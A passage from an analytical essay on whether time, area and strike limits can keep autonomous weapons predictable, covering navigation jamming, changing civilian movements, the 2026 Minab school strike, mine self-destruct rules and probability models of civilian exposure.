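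Russia's intentions are also disputed. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia deliberately diverts drones towards the Baltic states and that Ukraine has intelligence to prove it, according to RBC-Ukraine. Western officials have mostly treated the incursions as accidents, and the interference may be a by-product of Russia's attempts to protect its ports.

The published findings do not establish whether the drones had lost their positions or were calculating false ones, which is the most important unknown for the fourth premise. Software could have detected a lost position and ended the flight, but a convincing false position would not have triggered that response. The findings do show that interference can plausibly carry armed drones across a national border against their users' wishes, a much larger error than the margins in the table allow for.

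### Ending the engagement or asking an operator

The U.S. Department of Defense requires a weapon that cannot keep to its limits to break off its attack or get input from an operator. If the enemy has jammed its link to the operator, it can only break off.

Jamming is one of the main reasons to want autonomous weapons. A drone that can choose its own target may be able to complete its mission after losing its link, which would make a drone that needs a pilot useless. But if the autonomous drone must stop whenever it cannot reliably determine its position and cannot contact an operator, it may stop exactly where the army hoped autonomy would help.

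Some designers appear to have omitted the remote-control link. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation into Russian drones with small onboard AI computers. The drones had no antennas for remote control, which was one sign that they flew autonomously. A drone without such an antenna cannot get input from an operator even when nobody is jamming.

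The same investigation describes a case where a geographic limit probably would not have helped. On 6 July 2026, operators sent a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and it selected its own target near the end of the flight. Its software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to steer around a building, exploded near the station and killed three civilians. It had reached roughly the place its operators chose, so accurate positioning would not have prevented the deaths. An operator with a working video link might have called off the attack, if they had wanted to spare the people there.

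The American rule also does not specify how much evidence a weapon needs that it is inside its area. The rule could allow the weapon to continue until it detects that it is outside, or only while it has good evidence that it is inside. These readings give the same result when navigation works, but the first would allow a jammed weapon to continue even when it cannot determine its position. The second, stricter reading fits the rule's purpose better, since commanders can hardly intend a weapon to strike at an unknown location.

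Neither reading deals with successful spoofing, which gives the weapon evidence that looks good that it is within its limits. Developers therefore have to reduce that risk before the weapon enters service.

Ending an engagement can also be dangerous. A weapon that has lost its position may be unable to return to base, and if it falls, it comes down with its explosives on board. Three of the four drones in Finland landed with their explosives intact. Designers have to decide in advance whether the weapon should disarm itself, detonate high in the air or keep circling in case the signal returns.

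Operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons, as the ICRC notes, so the weapons' record provides little evidence of how they would perform without a link to an operator.

### Loss of signal as a limit

Defenders of operating limits can argue that a jammed weapon remains predictable if it can usually detect that it has lost a signal, because engineers can then make the signal a condition of striking. An opponent who jams the signal can force the weapon to abort, which is a military disadvantage, but cannot make it strike in the wrong place.

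Requiring a recent signal before a strike works better with an operator's link than with satellite navigation, because an enemy may be able to fake satellite signals. Suppose the weapon may strike only if it has received a coded message from its operator within the past ten seconds. An enemy without the key can block these messages but cannot forge them, or reuse old ones if each message carries a new number. The weapon still selects its own targets, so it remains autonomous. However, the message shows only that the operator has not called off the attack, not that the weapon is in the right place.

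Armies may reject a rule that a weapon must always stop when it loses its signal, because too many missions would fail. If the enemy jams 80 missions out of 100, a weapon that follows the rule can complete at most 20. Commanders would then have a strong incentive to remove the rule, and a rival weapon without it would look four or five times as useful.

A compromise is to start a countdown when the weapon loses its signal. An opponent can trigger the countdown by jamming but cannot extend it. Suppose a munition with the inertial system described above flies at 180 kilometres an hour and loses satellite navigation 12 kilometres from its permitted square. It arrives after four minutes with a drift of about 125 metres. If its commander has allowed ten minutes without a signal, it can search for another six, staying 309 metres inside every edge to allow for drift, and must then stop.

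The countdown is reliable only if the last position before it was accurate. If someone was already spoofing the receiver, the munition starts with an error that its margin does not cover. Soldiers can avoid this by launching from a point surveyed on the ground and running the inertial system from there. The munition would then need no satellites to reach a target five minutes away, provided its sensors were good enough.

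This is much harder on long flights. After six hours, the same inertial system would have drifted by about 11 kilometres, more than twice the width of the square, so the weapon would depend on several correct map matches. The fourth premise is therefore weak for time limits and for short flights with good inertial sensors, but much stronger for long-range weapons that rely on satellites. It is stronger still for any limit that depends on who is inside the square, because clocks and inertial sensors cannot detect whether civilians have arrived.

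## Civilians whose movements and status change

A limit may allow an autonomous weapon to strike only where no civilians are present. Even if the weapon works perfectly and the enemy does nothing, that condition can stop being met, for instance when a family drives back into the area to fetch its belongings. Retesting the weapon would not help, because the earlier results still hold for an area without civilians. The commander's information is out of date, and only another look at the area can correct it.

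### Three kinds of change

Movement is the simplest change. Families flee an advance and return when it stalls, sometimes just for an hour to feed their animals. A queue can form within minutes of a rumour that a lorry has brought flour. Some families travel at night because they think it is safer. A weapon used only in darkness to spare school buses, as Trumbull suggests, may therefore encounter civilians it would not have encountered by day. In April 1999, a NATO aircraft released a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia. A passenger train reached the bridge before the bomb hit, and at least ten people died.

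Objects can also change status without any change that a sensor would detect. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that soldiers use only temporarily. Suppose a commander sees soldiers board the bus at 8:00, which makes it a military objective, and activates a munition that will strike buses of that type until 9:30. The soldiers get off at 8:30, and by 9:00 the bus is a civilian object taking people to work, with the same shape and engine heat as before. The ICRC concludes that armies may not classify such objects wholesale in advance, because attackers have to keep checking that a proposed target is still a military one.

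The same behaviour can also mean different things. A line of lorries driving away from the front at night may be a supply column going back for more ammunition or villagers fleeing. In April 1999, NATO pilots attacked what they thought was a Serbian military convoy near Gjakova, in Kosovo, and killed about 70 civilians, many of them refugees riding on tractors and trailers. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The movements are the same whatever the motive, but the thief may be attacked during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, and remains protected if it is personal gain.

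Better sensors help mainly with the first kind of change, because they can detect a person who walks into view. They help less with the bus and hardly at all with the thief. Watching for longer does not always help either. In Kabul in August 2021, American forces followed a white car for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. He was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

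### Measuring where civilians are

Studies that measure wartime movement with phone and social media data give some idea of how precisely anyone could know that an area is empty. *Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data* (Leasure, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) estimates each region's population every day, by age and sex, by combining pre-war population data with the number of active Facebook users, which Facebook provides to advertisers. It estimates that 5.3 million people had moved to another region within Ukraine in the first three weeks after the Russian invasion of February 2022.

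In simplified form, the calculation is:

population now = population before × (users now / users before)

If a region had a million people and 400,000 users before the war, and 300,000 users were still active, its estimated population would be 750,000. If a power cut had kept another 40,000 users offline, the estimate would fall to 650,000 even though nobody else had left. The method works only if the ratio of users to residents stays roughly constant or researchers can correct for changes in it.

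The International Organization for Migration obtained a higher figure, 6.48 million, from a telephone survey of 2,000 people in mid-March 2022. The survey counts people who fled to another town in their own region as displaced, but the Facebook estimate does not. If about 15 per cent of respondents are displaced, sampling error alone makes the survey's national total uncertain by about a tenth in either direction.

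Estimates this good are valuable to a relief agency deciding where to send blankets, but they are far too coarse for setting a weapon's limits. A Ukrainian region covers about 22,000 square kilometres on average, roughly 900 times the area of a five-kilometre square. In a region of a million people, a 1 per cent error is 10,000 people, any of whom might be inside the square.

Finer data exist, but they are weakest at showing that an area is empty, which is what a commander would want to use them for. Maps that Facebook's owner, Meta, has supplied to relief agencies count users in eight-hour blocks and leave out any map square with fewer than ten. A blank square could therefore contain nine users, or about 90 people if only one resident in ten appears in the data. Such data can still justify closing an area to a weapon, because many active phones are good evidence that people are there.

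A drone camera can show a particular field at a particular moment, so the remaining problem is how long its picture stays valid. Suppose the camera shows no civilians in the permitted square or in a belt of land around it. Nobody can then enter the square from outside until they have had time to cross the belt:

| How long the square must stay empty | Belt needed against people on foot (5 km/h) | Belt needed against cars (50 km/h) |
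|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.4 km | 4 km |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 km | 25 km |
| 6 hours | 30 km | 300 km |

Near open roads, a single look at the area can therefore support a time limit of only minutes. It might support half an hour where people can arrive only on foot, or longer if a river or a destroyed bridge blocks the way. A limit of hours needs repeated observation or a physical barrier that keeps people out. Even the five-minute figure depends on the camera showing everyone, and it cannot show people in cellars or under trees. Someone also has to notice what the camera shows. In the Kabul case, a U.S. Air Force review found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, but the people conducting the strike missed the child.

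### Population estimates in Gaza

A New York Times investigation found in December 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza had often used a simple statistical model to assess the risk to civilians in individual buildings. The model relied mainly on mobile-phone use in the wider neighbourhood rather than close surveillance of the target building, which had been common in earlier wars. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but told the newspaper that its methods complied with the law.

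That April, the Israeli magazine +972 had reported that if half of a neighbourhood's residents appeared to have left, the software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five.

Such a model can estimate a neighbourhood's population correctly and still be badly wrong about a single house. If ten houses have ten residents each and half the people leave, an average of five per house is correct. But if the 50 who stay gather in the two houses with the strongest walls, each of those holds 25 people and the other eight are empty. An officer who expects five people in one of the crowded houses underestimates the number at risk by a factor of five. Families in a bombarded city have good reasons to gather like this, and many of their phones may be off because they have no electricity.

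The investigation bears on how commanders might decide where to activate autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence about how those weapons behave, because people chose these targets and approved the strikes. An officer who must certify that a district is empty before launching a loitering munition would probably start from similar data, and the same clustering would make the district look safer than its most crowded buildings are.

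### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

The building had changed status years earlier. It once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which fenced it off before it became a school, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Air Force Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the building from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

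In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary U.S. military investigation had found that the United States was responsible for the school strike and had made a targeting mistake. Officers at U.S. Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains how reviewers could miss the error. Recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

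Later accounts suggest that the military had chances to correct its record of the site. The Decoder, drawing on other outlets' reporting, describes an overlooked note that identified the site as a school. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

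The role of artificial intelligence is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people for the school strike. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review also cited overreliance on AI, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. Both accounts could be correct, since relying too much on software is a human mistake.

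The full official findings may settle this, but their release has been slow. According to a CNN story on the website of TV station KEYT, members of Congress said the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections.

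People approved the target at Minab, and the missiles flew to coordinates that officers had prepared, so they were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. A weapon restricted to radars or missile launchers might not have struck the building. The case is still relevant because planners would use the same kind of records to set the limits of an autonomous weapon. If they had used the old data to mark the base as a permitted area, the school would have been inside it.

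Minab also shows a weakness of short missions as a safeguard. A ten-minute limit reduces how much can change after launch, but it does not correct information that was already a decade out of date when the commander activated the weapon. A commander therefore has to know how old the information is as well as how long the weapon will stay active.

### How the fighting moves civilians

The start of the war changed who was at the school that morning. Amnesty International reports that American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9.45 local time, and cites the provincial governor's statement that the missiles hit the school an hour later. Most of the witnesses and news reports that Airwars collected put the strike at about 11.20. By the time of the strike, staff had learned that the war had begun and were calling parents to fetch their children. Many bereaved parents said that the first call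 came half an hour or less before the strike.

Some children had left the school by the time the missiles struck, and parents were arriving. Seven parents were among the dead. The campaign that included the strike caused these movements, which within half an hour would have made a headcount from an ordinary school day too high for children and too low for adults.

People moved again after the first missile hit. Airwars records a Red Crescent doctor's account that staff took a group of pupils to the prayer room for protection, and that the second missile hit that area too. After any explosion, some people run for shelter while relatives and rescuers run towards the damage. A weapon that can strike several times may therefore be activated over an empty street, and its first strike may then draw a crowd there.

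The law requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The ICRC notes that using an autonomous weapon could make such a warning impossible, and that attackers may then have to choose another weapon. Warnings are also meant to make civilians move, so a successful one changes the civilian locations on which the commander based the weapon's limits. Suppose an autonomous weapon may not strike in a town of 10,000 people but may strike on the road outside it, which is usually empty. A warning persuades 8,000 residents to leave by that road over four hours. The town still has 2,000 people in it, and the road now carries 2,000 civilians an hour through the area where the weapon may strike.

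Evacuation orders have the same effect on a larger scale. On 13 October 2023, Israel told about 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to move south within 24 hours. Many did, which emptied some districts and crowded others. Many also stayed, so an order to leave is not evidence that an area contains only fighters. Civilians who stay keep their legal protection.

Some of this movement is predictable. In *Mobile Phone Data Reveal the Effects of Violence on Internal Displacement in Afghanistan*, Tai, Mehra and Blumenstock (2022) analysed four years of anonymised phone records and found that violence involving Islamic State and attacks with many deaths caused the most displacement, and that people from outlying areas tended to flee to provincial capitals. Before an attack, a commander could use such patterns to exclude likely refuges and the roads leading to them from the weapon's area of operation,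 but the patterns would not show whether a particular family had already set out.

### Barriers, military targets and empty places

A fence addresses these problems most completely because it keeps civilians out whether or not anyone foresaw them. If a bus or convoy cannot enter an area, its status cannot change there and no one has to interpret its behaviour inside. States have used this approach for mines, and the amended protocol to the CCW sets rules for fencing, monitoring and other protective measures.

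An army must control the ground to build and watch a fence. It can do this around its own air base but usually not behind enemy lines, where it would want to use loitering munitions. An announced exclusion zone is much weaker than a fence, since it keeps out only people who hear the announcement, believe it and have somewhere else to go. Even the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, a fortified strip about four kilometres wide, contains a South Korean farming village.

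Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, deals well with changes of status. A tank does not switch between military and civilian use, so the attacker does not have to guess its purpose from how it is driven. The ICRC considers this restriction necessary. Earlier drafts in the United Nations talks contained it, including the December 2025 draft, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

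The restriction makes a target's status more stable, but that status can still change. In August 2022, Ukraine displayed wrecked and captured Russian tanks along Kyiv's main street, and families came to look at them. A weapon that searched for tank shapes could have found many matches there, although destroying a wreck would have had no military advantage. Such cases are rare enough that a geographic limit can exclude most of them.

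The more serious gap is that a target profile describes the target but not its surroundings. If a crew parks a working tank beside a block of flats, the tank is still a military objective and the profile still matches. But the blast may kill civilians in the flats, and a commander who does not know they are there cannot judge whether the attack is proportionate. This is why the ICRC also wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and under human supervision.

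Choosing places where civilians are rare, such as deserts, also reduces false matches. But it lowers the expected number of bystanders by less than the average civilian density suggests, because civilians and soldiers often use the same roads, wells and bridges.

Suppose 50 civilians are in a desert area ten kilometres square, and a strike on a tank endangers anyone within 100 metres. If the civilians are spread evenly across the area, strikes will endanger an average of about one person for every 64 tanks attacked. If all 50 are instead travelling, evenly spaced, along the area's only road, which is ten kilometres long, and the tank is also on that road, the average is one person per strike. The commander needs a recent view of the road to judge an attack on that tank, because the average for the whole area understates the danger there by a factor of 64.

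## Limits on duration, area and number of strikes

The main reply to the sceptical argument is that information about a battlefield stays accurate for a short time, such as a few minutes for a drone's picture of an empty road. A commander cannot know in June where refugees will be in December, or what decoys the enemy will have built by then. But people walk at about five kilometres an hour, lorries rarely exceed 80, and a village does not appear overnight. If a weapon can strike only once, in one valley, within the next ten minutes, its user needs to know only what is in the valley now and what could reach it in that time.

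This reply to the sceptic can hold even if opponents adapt every six weeks and engineers never finish listing the conditions of combat. It requires only that most things on a battlefield change at a limited speed, so that conditions that are unpredictable over months can still be predictable over minutes.

### From a Stockholm workshop to a United Nations draft

In June 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC held a two-day workshop on what human control over autonomous weapons would require in practice. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) drew on that workshop to propose three kinds of control. Users can restrict the weapon itself, including its targets, how long it is active and the area it operates in. They can restrict its surroundings, for example by fencing off ground or enforcing an exclusion zone at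 sea. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene.

The case for limits on time and area rests on what Boulanin and colleagues call distancing, meaning that a weapon may strike hours or even months after someone activates it, and anywhere within its area. The longer it operates and the larger its area, the less its user can generally foresee, because soldiers may surrender and civilians may arrive. If a weapon has to stay active for a long time, Boulanin and colleagues would compensate with a narrower target profile and a smaller area.

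Some experts at the workshop expected better technology to overcome most of the legal difficulties, while others thought the law would limit autonomy however good the machines became. Both groups accepted the same three kinds of control as a minimum, which may explain why the proposal has lasted. But the participants relied on legal argument and fictional scenarios, and nobody measured how much a shorter mission reduces mistakes. Boulanin and colleagues also doubted that restricting the weapon would be enough by itself in most battles, and wanted human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

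The ICRC (2021) likewise based its formal position on how hard it is to anticipate and limit these weapons' effects. In 2023 the United Nations expert group concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. According to a UN transcript, the group's next mandate required it to build on its earlier conclusions.

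The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS added the number of engagements and a defined perimeter to the list of limits. It also provides that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. Without this rule, the software could extend its own time limit. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) restated the case for limits on targets, area, duration, situations and scale before the Review Conference. None of these documents specifies a number of minutes or square kilometres.

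The limits on duration, area and engagements may have survived the last round of talks. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post report that on the final day of the September session, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting to work on the text, and the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. The deletions included a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before a strike. Neither 谭 nor Human Rights Watch lists these limits among the deletions. But Løvold reports that the instrument that states agreed in November to draw up may not be binding.

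### Area multiplied by time

Trumbull's article for the Lieber Institute describes a weapon that loiters for 24 hours over 100 square miles in search of tanks. Civilians are unlikely to be near a tank it finds in an open field during fighting, but many may be near the same tank driving through a town, and a commander who is not watching may not know they are there.

*Exposure*, the area multiplied by the active time, measures how much can happen while a weapon is able to strike. Trumbull's weapon has an exposure of 2,400 square-mile-hours. A weapon active for 15 minutes over one square mile has an exposure of 0.25, which is 9,600 times smaller.

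Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at a constant rate of 0.01 per square mile per hour. The expected number of entries is the rate multiplied by the exposure. If the vehicles arrive independently of each other, the chance of at least one entry is:

1 − e^(−rate × area × time)

| | Long mission | Short mission |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 square miles | 1 square mile |
| Active time | 24 hours | 15 minutes |
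| Expected entries | 24 | 0.0025 |
| Chance of at least one entry | Almost 100% | 0.25% |

Civilian vehicles are practically certain to enter the area during the long mission, so its commander has to judge in advance what the weapon would do to each of them. The commander of the short mission can expect one civilian vehicle to enter in about 400 such missions.

Modest cuts to a very long mission barely reduce the chance of an entry. If the commander halves the 24 hours to 12, the expected number of entries falls from 24 to 12, and at least one is still almost certain. The exposure has to fall by 97 per cent, to about 69 square-mile-hours, to bring the chance down to 50 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, the commander has to limit the exposure to about one square-mile-hour. Once the chance is that low, halving the area or the time roughly halves it.

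The weapon also may not strike every civilian vehicle that enters the area. If it encounters every vehicle that enters and mistakes one civilian vehicle in ten for a target, the chance of a wrongful strike on a new arrival during the short mission is about 1 in 4,000.

### When the rate is not constant

Civilian traffic is not as even as this calculation assumes. The 24 vehicles that enter Trumbull's 100 square miles in a day might all arrive within an hour, along a road that crosses only five of those square miles. The average rate would still be 0.01 vehicles per square mile per hour, but the rate in those five square miles during that hour would be 4.8. For a 15-minute mission over one of those square miles during that hour, the expected number of entries would be 1.2, and the chance of at least one would be 70 per cent. The chance would be zero for the same mission anywhere else or at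 any other time.

Using an average rate in the formula fails, for example, when tanks and civilians share a desert road. The formula still works if the commander replaces the single product with a sum over each place and moment, using the local rate for each.

Vehicles also travel together. If civilians always arrive in convoys of 20, the expected number of entries in the short mission stays at 0.0025, but the chance of a convoy is one in 8,000. If one arrives, a weapon with 20 warheads could do far more harm than a commander would expect from the average. A limit on the number of strikes matters most in such cases, because it restricts the harm from a rare event the commander did not foresee.

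A rate per square mile can also make small areas look safer than they are. It suits vehicles that start their journeys inside the area, such as farmers' vehicles leaving their yards. Vehicles from outside have to cross the boundary, and a one-mile square has a hundredth of the area of a ten-mile square but a tenth of the boundary. If all the traffic comes from outside and crosses the boundary evenly, the expected number of entries during the short mission is 0.025, ten times the estimate based on area.

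The largest omission is the vehicles already inside the area when the mission begins. Suppose each vehicle that enters a square mile stays there for two hours on average. At an entry rate of 0.01 vehicles an hour, the square mile contains 0.02 vehicles on average at any time, so there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one is there when the commander activates the weapon. That is eight times the chance that one will enter during the next 15 minutes. Shortening the mission further does not reduce the chance that a vehicle is already there. The commander has to look for such vehicles first, and a 15-minute limit is much more useful after a careful search.

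### A munition that mistakes one school bus in ten

Trumbull's longest example shows how a commander might use such limits to compensate for a known weakness. He imagines a drone that loiters over a set area for a set time, looks for enemy armoured vehicles, dives into the first one it finds and explodes. In tests, it recognises armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull grants that the risk of hitting a bus full of children seems unacceptable at first sight, since destroying one armoured vehicle is a fairly modest gain.

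Trumbull then reduces the risk in steps. The operator launches the drone only at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. The operator also confirms where the schools are and programs the drone not to fly within 500 feet of them, since school buses are usually parked there overnight. In a city, a smaller warhead reduces the danger to people near a real target. Trumbull concludes that the operator may still not know when or where the drone will strike, but can be confident that it will not strike civilian objects or cause excessive harm. All the improvement comes from how the operator uses the drone, since the software is still just as poor at recognising buses.

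The example assumes that the town keeps its peacetime timetable. When people evacuate a town ahead of an advancing army, school buses are among the first vehicles officials requisition, and the buses may drive at night to avoid artillery observers. In December 2016, buses carried thousands of people out of eastern Aleppo, sometimes through the night.

In such an evacuation, limiting the drone to night use means it flies when the buses are full. The 500-foot zones then protect empty car parks, and a bus that picks up families at a school and leaves at 60 kilometres an hour is out of the zone in about nine seconds. If ten buses pass beneath the drone, each with a one-in-ten chance of being mistaken for an armoured vehicle, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The one-in-ten figure may also be wrong at night. If testers measured it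 in daylight, the night-only rule, which was meant to make the drone safer, puts it in conditions where it was not tested.

Darkness and distance from schools help only because buses are usually empty or absent under those conditions, which may not be true in war. A limit of 15 minutes and one square mile does not depend on civilian timetables in the same way, because it reduces what can enter the area at any hour, though by more at some hours than at others. The objection applies to Trumbull's particular settings but not to his method, since an operator who knew about the evacuation could exclude the road and launch only after a recent look at the area.

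Trumbull relies on the Pentagon's directive to ensure that designers give operators such settings, because it requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. That requirement may change. 谭, citing The Washington Post, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, and the government had not published a new version by late September.

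### Time limits on mines

States first put a time limit on an autonomous weapon in 1907. A Hague convention of that year prohibits unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The treaty ties the limit to the user's loss of control, as the countdown for a jammed munition does.

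On land, the CCW's amended protocol uses two mechanisms to enforce its 30-day and 120-day limits on scattered anti-personnel mines. A *self-destruction* mechanism blows the mine up after a set time. A *self-deactivation* feature makes the mine inoperable when an essential component, such as its battery, runs out. The protocol permits up to one mine in ten to outlast the first mechanism. If that many do, the second may fail in at most one in 100 of them.

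If an army scatters 100,000 mines, these rules permit up to 10,000 to remain after a month and up to 100 to remain dangerous after four months. The protocol sets no such periods for scattered anti-vehicle mines. These need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", together with a back-up that stops the mine from working once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC wants a similar back-up for autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise. But a timer cannot detect when a weapon stops serving its military purpose, so someone must still give the engineer a limit in minutes or days.

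The 1991 Gulf War is the best-known combat test of self-destructing mines. American forces scattered about 118,000 of them, with timers that could run for hours or days. The U.S. government has said that tests of tens of thousands of mines produced almost no failures. But a contractor that cleared one sector of Kuwait reported finding nearly 2,000 American mines that had not destroyed themselves, about 1.7 per cent of all those American forces used.

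This figure does not show how many mines were still dangerous. Some may never have armed themselves, and the batteries in others had probably run down, but clearance workers had to treat each one as live. The failure rate would have met the protocol's 10 per cent standard, but it was much worse than the tests suggested. Some American commanders had been reluctant to use the mines because they feared killing their own soldiers and obstructing their own advance.

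The ICRC notes that an overwhelming majority of states decided restrictions of this kind were not enough for anti-personnel mines. These states banned the mines altogether in 1997. Part of the problem was how long the limits allowed a mine to stay active. A mine that destroys itself after 30 days, exactly as designed, can still kill any farmer who steps on it before then. It covers very little ground, but it stays active 2,880 times as long as a munition that operates for 15 minutes.

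The Gulf War mines also show why testers have to examine how often a time limit fails. Suppose one munition in 1,000 does not switch off after 15 minutes and stays active for 30 days. The average active time then almost quadruples, from 0.25 hours to 0.97 hours. A loitering munition will run out of fuel long before 30 days pass, but if it comes down intact, it may lie in a field like a mine.

### Munitions that search for seconds

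Some artillery shells already work with limits much tighter than 15 minutes. A *sensor-fused munition* is a warhead that searches the ground beneath it and fires only if it detects something that matches its target profile. The German SMArt and the French-Swedish BONUS are shells of this type, each carrying two such warheads:

1. An observer or drone reports armoured vehicles, and a gun crew fires the shell at that location.
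2. The shell opens above the area after a flight of about a minute and releases its warheads.
3. Each warhead spins as it falls, so that its sensors sweep the ground in a spiral.
4. If the sensors detect a match, the warhead fires a slug of metal down through the vehicle's thin roof armour.
5. If they detect nothing, the warhead is designed to destroy itself.

The search lasts seconds and covers a circle roughly 200 metres across. If it lasts ten seconds and civilian vehicles enter at the same rate of 0.01 per square mile per hour, the chance that one enters the circle during the search is about one in three million. If vehicles stay for two hours on average, the chance that one is already in the circle is about one in 4,000. Nearly all the remaining risk therefore comes from vehicles that the observer missed or that arrived while the shell was in flight.

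The Convention on Cluster Munitions severely restricts weapons of this kind, but it exempts a munition with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The cap on submunitions limits the number of strikes and can be verified by counting the warheads.

The CBU-105, an American bomb based on similar technology, carries 40 warheads, well above that limit. After the Saudi-led coalition dropped such bombs in Yemen in 2015, investigators found warheads that had neither struck a target nor destroyed themselves, some of them near villages. People may therefore remain in danger after the weapon's short search ends if the self-destruction mechanism fails.

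Sensor-fused munitions are good evidence that an autonomous weapon can be useful within very tight limits, but weaker evidence that its sensors will identify targets correctly. A bus that stops beside a tank just before the shell opens may be inside the search area, and ten seconds is too short for anyone to intervene.

### Changes since the last test

A short mission limits how much can change after launch, but conditions may already have changed since the weapon was last tested. If the enemy has repainted its lorries, or the weapon last passed a test two years ago, its recognition software may be unreliable at launch. An expiry date for test evidence addresses this problem, but an army at war may ignore it.

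Tight limits on duration and area offer some protection even when the software fails completely. Suppose the share of civilian vehicles that the weapon mistakes for targets has risen unnoticed from one in ten to all of them. Over 24 hours and 100 square miles, a weapon with enough warheads and fuel would on average strike 24 civilian vehicles instead of 2.4. In the 15-minute mission, after a search has confirmed that the square mile is empty, the chance of striking a civilian vehicle rises from one in 4,000 to one in 400. The higher chance is still low, and the commander can calculate it without knowing anything about the software.

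Such a calculation requires less evidence about the weapon and more about the place where it operates. The commander needs a sound estimate of how many civilians are in the square mile and how fast others could arrive, which a drone can help provide on the same day. The weapon also has to stay in the right square mile and stop on time. It measures time and counts strikes internally, so those limits can remain dependable even when the recognition software is out of date. Location is harder to guarantee, because spoofing can move a munition into the next valley, over ground that nobody has checked.

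This protection covers only harm to civilians. A limit can help the commander predict whom the weapon will endanger, but it gives almost no information about whether the weapon will hit the tank, and after two years of enemy countermeasures it may well miss.

### Ten thousand missions

A 0.25 per cent chance is small for one mission, but armies may launch cheap munitions in very large numbers. An army that launches 300 a day will have launched 10,000 in about five weeks. If each mission has 0.0025 expected entries, the 10,000 missions have 25 in total, slightly more than Trumbull's single 24-hour mission. If the weapons mistake one civilian vehicle in ten for a target, the army can expect 2.5 wrongful strikes, and the chance of at least one is 92 per cent.

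Dividing a long search into short missions helps only if people use the intervals to look at the ground again, cancel some missions and move others. If the commander launches each mission automatically as the last one ends, 9,600 short missions have the same total exposure as one long mission. If a fresh look before each launch prevents nine entries in ten, the 10,000 missions have 2.5 expected entries and 0.25 expected wrongful strikes.

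The intervals also give a commander who discovers a wrongful strike after the first thousand missions time to stop the rest, provided someone investigates quickly. Being able to stop matters because the errors may not be independent. All the munitions use the same software, and an evacuation that puts buses on the roads at night raises the risk for every munition over those roads at once. The average of 25 entries may then come from many weeks with few or no entries and one night with many.

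The December 2025 draft does little to limit how the risk to civilians adds up over many strikes, because an army could comply with a limit of one strike per munition and still launch any number of munitions. Commanders who judge attacks one at a time may each act reasonably, but the ministry that bought the munitions can foresee that a few will strike civilians.

A cumulative limit would address this. If a government wants no more than one expected entry in 10,000 missions, each mission can have an exposure of at most 0.01 square-mile-hours, such as a tenth of a square mile for six minutes. Or a headquarters could set a monthly total and deduct each mission from it, using the local rate of civilian traffic. This would at least make someone responsible for the total, though no state is publicly known to do it.

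### Opponents who act within minutes

A front line moves little in fifteen minutes, but the assumption that a battlefield changes slowly is weakest when an enemy is trying to change it. Smoke grenades work in seconds, and a crew can inflate a decoy in minutes. A bus at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a square mile in about two minutes, so an enemy willing to endanger civilians could bring them into the area while the weapon is searching.

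To react within the time limit, however, the enemy has to notice the weapon, recognise it and have the right equipment nearby. To be ready everywhere in Trumbull's 100 square miles, an army might need a decoy crew in each square mile. The commander chooses the place and starting time, and during one short mission the enemy has little chance to learn which trick works. If the search lasts ten seconds, an unprepared enemy can hardly react.

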